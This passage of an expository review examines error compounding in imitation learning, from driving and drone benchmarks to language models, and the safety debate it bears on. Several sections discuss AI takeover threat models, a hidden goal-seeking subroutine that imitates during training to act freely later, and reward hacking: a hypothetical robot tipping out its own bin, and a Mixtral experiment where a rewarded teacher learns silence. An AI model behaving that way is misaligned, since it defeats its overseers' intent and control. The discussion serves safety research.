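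The simulator exaggerates this danger because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and can't brake for a car that diverges from the recording. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each from the combined method and adversarial imitation. Another vehicle hit the car after it had diverged from the recording in 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of adversarial imitation's. A small reward for progress made the combined policy travel much farther without a large loss of safety.

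### Driving models in 2026

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six released driving models on 269 turns at junctions, using three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives and can show the view from wherever the car goes. The models passed 36% of the turns on average. But four of them also had a score on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades plans made from recorded drives, and those four succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns there. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100% of the turns in the simulators.

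Different models failed in different ways. These are the results for four of them on one simulator, HUGSIM:

| Model | Passed | Left the road | At-fault collision | Didn't take the turn | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57% | 36% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| garage | 51% | 22% | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| WA-JEPA | 68% | 6% | 3% | 20% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 42% | 17% | 2% | 6% | 30% |

A pass rate doesn't distinguish between leaving the road, missing a turn and stalling, though their consequences can differ. On HUGSIM, nearly every time a car left the road, it hit something beside it. A car that misses its turn may just continue along the wrong street, and one that stalls may block the junction.

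The same models steer back much more reliably on straight roads. On another of the simulators, three of the released models passed 33% to 41% of turns but about 90% of equally long straight stretches. In a junction, a small heading error can cause a failure. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance made three policies, including one the team trained, fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs.

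Gao and colleagues also trained a lane-keeping model to turn. Its pass rate on one simulator rose from 19% to 51% with training on recorded drives, and to 76% with a version of DAgger and a set of speed rules. Without the labels for states the model reached by itself, the pass rates on the three simulators were 9 to 15 percentage points lower.

Artificial disturbances helped less than the ChauffeurNet results suggest. After training on pushes at junctions, the policy recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a policy that trained equally long without them. But it didn't get better at turns without a push, and on HUGSIM it got worse. It had come to rely too heavily on the planned route, which in one simulator lies meters away from the lane at corners. The ChauffeurNet tests used displaced starts, which resemble the training disturbances, so they may have overstated how well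 the car would recover from its own errors.

A car can also crash while following the right path. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driving assistant, with a similar method. Over three training runs, the final policy caused 44 front collisions in simulation, many of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions with known human timing, the car was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. Rules that keep up the car's speed may have contributed.

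### Why error on recorded drives is a poor guide to crashes

An *open-loop* test compares a model's predictions with a recorded drive, while a *closed-loop* test lets the model drive. Their results often conflict. ChauffeurNet's plain clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the full model on 10,000 test examples, yet it drove far worse. In *Lao Siji*, longer training on recordings gave the lowest prediction error among related versions, but also the largest increase in runs that scored zero because of an at-fault collision.

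*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies four limitations of open-loop tests. They use the expert's states instead of the model's own. They often penalize sensible alternatives, such as passing on the other side. They usually leave out rule violations and traffic that reacts. They also leave out the car's physics and the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

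The size of an error is also a poor guide to its consequences. In the turning tests on one simulator, rotating the failed plans toward the human path rescued 16 of 29 turns. The typical rotation was 0.7°, which moves the end of a 10-meter plan by 12 cm. Rotations of the same size in random directions rescued two. Average distance error would barely differ between a plan that corrects the car and one that lets it leave the road.

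*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between distance error and closed-loop score across seven planners. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score, which accounts for collisions, road boundaries and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop score across eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time.

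A correlation across planners doesn't guarantee that any one of them can make a turn, as the gap between 86% on NAVSIM and 36% in simulation suggests. Open-loop error may be more useful for comparing models within one family. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop loss as one type of network grew.

Closed-loop benchmarks can be misleading too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark in CARLA. Its comfort score gave a car full marks for every second it stood still, so across eight models the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. Measuring comfort per meter instead of per second and fixing several coding errors reduced the correlation to 0.06.

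Bench2Drive's default controller could also hide drift. In some situations, it overrode the model's steering in more than half of all frames and steered toward the next route point instead. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this override, UniAD's driving score on ten routes fell from 53 to 20, while another model, VAD, stayed at 52. A program that drove toward the next route point at a constant speed, without using any sensors, had scored 49.

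### A drone among trees

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, trained a 420-gram drone to fly through a forest using one camera. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed, and the policy chose only how fast to move left or right. Because the policy couldn't stop the drone, the drone would hit any tree it failed to steer around unless the pilot stepped in.

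Human pilots steer around trees early, so their recordings mostly show straight flight with trees off to the side. A clone that drifts toward a tree gets closer than the pilot ever did and needs a sharp turn that the data don't contain. The first cloned policy sometimes flew into large trees in plain view. After three rounds of DAgger, this rarely happened.

| Test area | Trees | Speed | Average distance between failures |
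|---|---|---|---|
| Park | One per 12 × 12 m | 1 m/s | About 50 m |
| Dense forest | One per 3 × 3 m | 1.5 m/s | About 40 m |

Those distances correspond to roughly 50 and 27 seconds of flight. In the forest, the human pilot averaged about 80 m between failures, because thin branches were hard for people to avoid too. Many of the drone's remaining failures came from poor sensing. In the park, 32% involved obstacles that were hard to see, such as branches and leaves, and 29% came from the camera's narrow view. In the latter, the drone typically turned away from one tree and hit another beside it that had left the camera's view. More corrections can't teach a policy to avoid a tree it can't see or remember. Without these two kinds of failure, the average distance would have been about 120 m in both areas.

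### Stalls, missed grasps and damaging contact

The robot-arm studies described earlier mostly report success rates, which count an arm that freezes, closes its gripper on nothing or breaks a cup equally as a failure. There is therefore little data on how often each happens, but the mechanisms are clear enough to compare.

A robot arm can stall much as a car does, for example when a policy without memory keeps no record of how long the arm has paused at a drawer handle. A stall in free space mainly wastes time.

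A missed grasp can lead to incoherent but harmless behavior. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues imagine a robot that should wash a cup but closes its gripper without securing the cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grip may not suit the cup, or the hand may have moved too late. If the policy treats a closed gripper as its cue for the next step, it will move the empty gripper to the sink and go through the motions of washing. But if the gripper has partly caught the cup, the robot may drop it on the way.

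Contact makes a small error more dangerous. Suppose the policy gives a position controller a target 1 cm inside a hard surface. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, the arm presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water. At 5,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 50 newtons, which may crush a paper cup. In free space, the same error would only put the hand 1 cm out of place.

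Goyal found that a network could predict from camera images and joint readings where the arm was likely to amplify an error if it continued with fixed actions. The network could only partly predict what would happen if the policy reacted. A robot might use these predictions to slow down before a delicate step, although a growing position error does not necessarily cause damage.

### Turning a crash into a stop

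The simplest safeguard is a speed limit. Halving a car's speed doubles the time before it reaches an obstacle and cuts its braking distance to a quarter. Bansal and colleagues suggest restricting a network's possible paths to those that obey the limit. Speed rules don't repair bad steering, though. *LaWanle* reports that removing the speed rules from its policy lowered the overall score on one simulator by 0.12, but the policy passed about as many turns as before.

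Emergency braking works separately from the policy. It has to start when the distance to an obstacle falls to

v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², this is about 35 m. The system has to detect the obstacle from at least that far away. It helps little if the car is sliding off the side of the road or another vehicle is about to hit it.

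A *fallback controller* takes over when the policy's plan breaks a safety rule, and might keep the car in its lane or stop it. But overriding the policy can also cause a crash. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues warn that the steering override in Bench2Drive can replace a sharp swerve around an obstacle with a gentler turn toward the route. A fallback therefore has to assess the situation at least as well as the policy it overrides.

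During the forest flights, Ross and colleagues kept the drone on a light tether and let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. This prevented many crashes but kept the drone out of the most dangerous states, so DAgger collected no labels for those states. They argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

### Where stopping is dangerous

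All these safeguards depend on the machine having somewhere safe to stop. A car that stops in a fast lane, at a blind bend or on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Alpamayo 1.5 stalled in 30% of its HUGSIM turns. On a real road, such a stall would be harmless only if other drivers could see the car in time.

Cutting a robot's power does not always stop it safely. A hovering drone will fall, and an arm without brakes may sag or drop what it is holding. Even an arm that stays still can do harm if it is holding a pan over a flame or pressing on someone's hand.

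In such cases, stopping safely takes further correct actions. The car has to pull over, the drone has to find a place to land, the walking robot has to put its foot down, and the arm has to set down its load. Ordinary demonstrations may contain few examples of these maneuvers starting after something has gone wrong.

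## Does a tendency to drift make an imitator safe or unsafe?

Drift causes accidents because a cloned policy tends to get worse at its task when it leaves its training data. Some people still see this loss of competence as a protection, because a system that maximizes a badly chosen reward may stay competent while pursuing the wrong thing, which they consider worse.

Suppose two cleaning robots start work in an unfamiliar building. One copies human cleaners, and it may get stuck behind a door or keep mopping the same corner. The other learned by trial and error to collect as much dirt as possible. It may discover that it can tip out its own bin, and then spend all night efficiently collecting the same dirt.

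### The case for imitation

The simplest argument for safety is that an imitator won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a reward maximizer may find creative and harmful ways to increase its reward. This holds even if a drifting policy does many things the expert never would, as long as those departures don't serve a goal. Taking over a company's servers, for example, requires a long series of skilled actions, which accidental errors are very unlikely to produce.

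*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rebuts six arguments that much more advanced systems that imitate people would threaten human extinction. It points out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. This reasoning relies on imitation succeeding, so it differs from the argument from drift, which concerns how imitation fails.

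David Krueger made one of the six arguments in 2019. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may take some of its recordings as examples of accomplishing X in the best possible way. In a new situation it would then pursue X optimally, which might include seizing resources to make sure of X. If Krueger is right, an imitator can stop acting like a human and still be competent, because two rules that agree on all the recordings can differ in other situations.

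Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data. A rule that people act like people in most situations but plan optimally in a few is more complicated than the rule that they always act like people. No recorded human has ever planned optimally in a sense that includes taking over the world, so even very careful human work looks different from optimal planning. This argument is persuasive for a system that learns from a wide range of human behavior. It is less persuasive for narrow tasks such as short mazes, where every recording may be optimal. However, a policy that has only learned to solve mazes can't do much damage.

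Another of the six arguments is that a hidden subroutine with its own goal might imitate people during training so that it can act freely later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this subroutine would only approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the subroutine with something simpler. They concede that this answer is not conclusive.

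### Power that no demonstrator has had

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, perhaps only because none was able to. We therefore can't learn from history what people would do with that much power. An imitator with such power would be in a state that no demonstration covers, and its behavior would depend on how it extrapolates.

One reply is that hardly anyone would want human extinction, even with unlimited power, because it would include their own family and friends. Another is that people usually gain power gradually, and many lose interest in acquiring more. A third is that there would probably be many imitators, none of them far ahead of the rest. Skeptics answer that plenty of people do seek wealth and power, and that an imitator with only human abilities is safe because it is weak, whatever its motives.

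The distinction matters because an imitator can easily stop being weak. A company can run thousands of copies of it at high speed, and together the copies have power that no demonstrator had, even if each is no cleverer than a person. Drift doesn't settle this disagreement either, because it makes a long and skillful misuse of power less likely but also makes the imitator less likely to keep behaving like the decent people in its data.

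### From incoherent to harmless

A language model that drifts in a chat window produces bad text, which does no harm until someone acts on it. A model that works as a software agent runs commands, sends messages or makes purchases by itself, and may do so before anyone reads its output. It could delete the wrong folder before anyone notices that its reasoning has stopped making sense.

The harm from drift depends on how hard it is to recover from the resulting mistakes. A wrong edit to a file under version control takes one command to undo. Nobody can unsend a confidential email, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. A stalled agent that repeats a failing request is usually harmless, unless each request costs money.

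Drift also doesn't degrade all of an agent's skills equally. An agent may lose track of which folder holds the temporary files and still issue a valid deletion command. A robot arm that drifts a few centimeters will often miss the cup, but a delete command works just as well on the wrong folder. The argument that drift makes an imitator safer is therefore strongest for harms that require a long plan and weakest for harms that require a single valid command.

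### Must long texts go wrong?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. These figures assume the ruinous task from earlier, in which the first mistake spoils everything after it. The chance of a flawless text shrinks exponentially with length, whereas in an unstable machine the size of an error grows exponentially.

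The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can repair an earlier one. LeCun's slide states the independence assumption, which he called a strong one in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats whether the assumptions hold as an empirical question, especially for systems in which a separate program checks the output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also rules out repair, by assuming that adding tokens never reduces the distance between the generated text and the correct text.

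Self-correction changes the result completely. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, but whenever it is wrong it has a 20% chance per step of noticing and getting back on track. In the long run it is wrong

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) = 4.8%

of the time, and this is as true after 1,000 steps as after 100. A text that contains a slip and its correction can still end with the right answer.

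When some actions can't be undone, the chance of success again falls exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. If one error in a hundred is irreversible, the same model has about a 91% chance of avoiding an irreversible error over 1,000 steps and about a 39% chance over 10,000. Self-correction therefore helps a model that is drafting an answer more than an agent that acts on every step.

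*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the idea that every token carries the same risk. It proposes that a few key tokens hold a long text together, and that the rest are nearly safe:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. With 20 key tokens out of 1,000, a 1% error rate on those and 0.001% on the others, the text is correct about 81% of the time. The benefit comes from the paper's further assumption that k grows more slowly than n, not from the uneven error rates, since a uniform rate with the same average also gives 81%. At the same two error rates, a text of 2,000 tokens with only 22 key tokens is correct about 79% of the time, compared with 66% if the average error rate stayed the same as in the shorter text.

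Errors do compound in generated text. Language models learn from human text but generate by continuing their own, a mismatch that researchers call *exposure bias*. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) analyzed this as imitation learning and found that accumulated error grew quadratically with length, as the classical bound allows. When the model always chose the most probable next token, compounding added more than 70% to its errors.

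### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's error rate stays constant over a long task. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors are errors of execution.

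Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, so that a wrong total carried over didn't count as a new error. These scores fell during the run too, which LeCun's formula can't explain because it assumes a constant error rate.

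To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. With a flawless history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The next answer became less accurate as the share of mistakes rose, and larger models were no less vulnerable. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation.

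If this explanation is right, the drift comes partly from good imitation. In human writing, a page with three wrong sums probably contains a fourth, so an accurate predictor should predict more mistakes after it has made some. The cloned car that kept braking after one mistake also used its own error as evidence about what the expert would do next.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may orient a model toward succeeding at the task instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason they give is that these models work through each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. This probably accounts for some of the difference, because removing the history helped the other models too. Asking models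 to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The task is artificial, and the models tested on it date from 2025. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one where the agent shops on a simulated website.

### Does inconsistent mean safe?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

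error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held within single questions, where attempts of above-average length were more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy.

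One of their experiments was behavioral cloning in the strict sense. They trained networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let the networks run on their own predictions. Incoherence rose with every step. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The smaller networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress.

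Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. They don't claim that such failures would be harmless, and their measure of inconsistency couldn't show that. For example, an agent that has to free up disk space might delete a different folder that somebody needed in each of ten runs. Its choices would be highly inconsistent, but it would do damage every time.

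A low failure rate can also produce a high error-incoherence score. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals one minus the failure rate, so a program that fails in one run out of ten scores 90% and one that always fails scores zero. RobertM makes the same objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that a model with very small variance and even smaller bias would count as very incoherent, although it could pursue a harmful goal almost perfectly. A reply on behalf of the paper agreed that the term was confusing, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment.

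The finding about length has held up better, but its cause is unclear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one. The spread would then come from the questions and not from anything the models do as they reason longer.

### How far are these models imitators?

A language model's first stage of training is behavioral cloning on human text, with log loss. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on example answers, which is also cloning, and then train it with rewards on its own outputs. The results of Hägele and colleagues for o3-mini and Sonnet 4 are therefore evidence about hybrids of imitation and reward training, while their bowl experiment is evidence about imitators.

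Training with rewards can reduce drift, but it also weakens the hopeful argument, because the model's output no longer depends only on what a person would write. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the models that withstood their own mistakes were the ones trained with rewards to reason. A developer who reduces drift this way needs another reason to trust the system.

One common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from the *base model*, the imitator it started as. The penalty usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the base model, which is the same quantity that on-policy distillation commonly minimizes between student and teacher. If the base model gives a behavior probability q, making that behavior certain requires a divergence of log(1/q), measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the model adopt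 with certainty any behavior to which the base model gives a probability of at least 1 in 22,000.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why limiting a new policy's divergence from an imitator may not keep it close to the people imitated. The imitator only approximates those people, and it can differ from them in the cases that matter. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it with probability 0.1%. The imitator is still an excellent approximation by the usual measure. A new policy that also presses the button 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

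Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In an unprecedented situation, this imitator assigns some probability to people suddenly doing something simple, and maximizing a reward is simple to describe. A policy can therefore behave like a person until the first unprecedented event and then pursue the reward almost perfectly. Its divergence from the imitator is at most the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the event and one further number, plus a constant. This limit doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators were or how long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly.

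Cohen and colleagues tested part of this reasoning with the language model Mixtral. They had it play a teacher talking to a student and rewarded it for positive emotion in the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. A separate model rated the original teacher's conversations higher 89% of the time.

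Most of the teacher's total penalty came from the first few silences. After those, the base model assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no penalty. The teacher, a reward maximizer, had in effect used the imitator's drift by pushing the conversation into a state where plain imitation would continue in the direction it wanted. In longer conversations with the same limit on total penalty, silence was at least as common. A small average penalty per token can therefore be misleading.

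The failure in the experiment was silence, which is dull rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems were too weak to show what the theorem describes, and that the theorem's ideal imitator is unrealistic. A tight enough budget would also have prevented the silence, but the system would have learned less from the reward.

### Asking when the models disagree

The same paper proposes a different base model that asks for help when it is uncertain. This model comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which considers a learner that can't restart. Cohen et al. note that a driver can learn from crashing only if the car is replaced after every crash.

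Their imitator starts with a countable set of possible demonstrator policies, each with a prior weight. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At every step, it proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the policies by their current weights, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of these top policies gives it.
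3. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator, whose choice then counts.

If three top policies give "left" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and give "right" the rest, the imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. It never asks when the policies agree and always asks when they contradict each other completely. In DAgger, the expert labels states the learner has already reached by mistake, whereas this imitator asks before it acts.

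Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among the top policies forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability of its own than the demonstrator would. The chance of asking also fades. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| the number of actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

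The sum runs over an infinite lifetime, so the imitator may never stop asking altogether, but it asks less and less often.

The safety theorem concerns any event that would have had a small probability p if the demonstrator had acted for all t steps. The probability that the imitator causes this event while the true policy stays among the top ones is at most

t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s / (27p)

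The bound goes to zero as p does, so the imitator won't do anything the demonstrator would never do, apart from the α/w chance that the true policy drops out of the top set. The bound doesn't require us to specify in advance which events are dangerous or to assume a limit on how bad they are.

For events that are only rare, the bound is extremely weak. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it drops below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−7,400). For short runs, the algorithm implies a tighter bound. Counting the cases where it asks the demonstrator, the imitator makes each action at most 1 + θ_t times as likely as the demonstrator would. An event can therefore become at most 2^t times as likely in t steps, and the limit is far lower once the imitator has nearly stopped asking.

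The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true policy must be in the set (realizability), which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. The environment must respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it, which fails if customers treat an email differently once they know software wrote it. The demonstrator must always be available. Somebody must also set α well below w without knowing w, and there is no general method for estimating w.

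Computation is a larger obstacle. If the set contains every program that runs in linear time, each weighted by its length, the imitator is computable in principle. But a true policy that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight w of about 2^(−1,000), and the limit on asking grows as the fourth power of 1/w. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* calls the method intractable. A small group of trained networks could stand in for the top policies, as in ThriftyDAgger's novelty test, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the one explanation that matters.

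An imitator that asks for help does work in a small example. An assistant at a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible policies over 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left.

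### Stopping when the situation has changed

*Learning When to Stop* studies selective imitation, which does not require someone to always be available to answer the learner. Goel and colleagues consider a policy that learns in one environment and then has to act in another, such as one trained to drive only on dry roads and then used in a blizzard. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the first environment, but only of the expert's states in the second, as in dashcam footage.

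For deterministic policies, the method first finds the policies that reproduce every recorded action. It picks one of them to act and a small group of others as *validators*. The acting policy stops as soon as a validator would choose a different action. The recordings from the new environment help the method choose validators that differ from the acting policy before it departs from the expert. Until it stops, the acting policy takes the same actions as the expert in the same states, so drift doesn't begin.

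Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in the old environment and will lose little compared with the expert before it stops in the new one. With n recorded runs from each environment and |Π| policies in the class, both the stopping rate and the loss, as a share of the largest possible cost, are at most of order

√(log|Π| / n)

apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the task doesn't appear, provided the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The constants are large, however. For a million policies and 95% confidence, the stated bound requires about two million runs from each environment to hold both quantities below 10%.

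A practical version needed far fewer. Goel and colleagues trained clones on 30 demonstrations, changed the environment and let the expert take over whenever a clone stopped. The table's last column shows what share of the performance gap between clone and expert was closed by the expert's help.

| Task | What changed | Stopped in old environment | Gap closed in new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
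| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

Part of these gains came from the expert finishing the runs. Outside the pendulum task, simpler rules based on disagreement within a group of networks did about as well. The method also works only if the change produces unfamiliar states in time. When the researchers gave the walker a single shove at the start, stopping closed none of the gap, because the states that followed looked like ordinary ones.

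The main guarantee counts only the cost before the policy stops, so it counts no further cost for a car that halts in a fast lane. A second version counts the whole run but assumes an expert can take over instantly and at no cost. Neither version limits how often the policy stops in the new environment, and after a large change the policy may stop in nearly every run.

The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. These are easy to get for a city where people already drive, but they can't exist for a situation no demonstrator has been in, such as holding far more power than any person has held.
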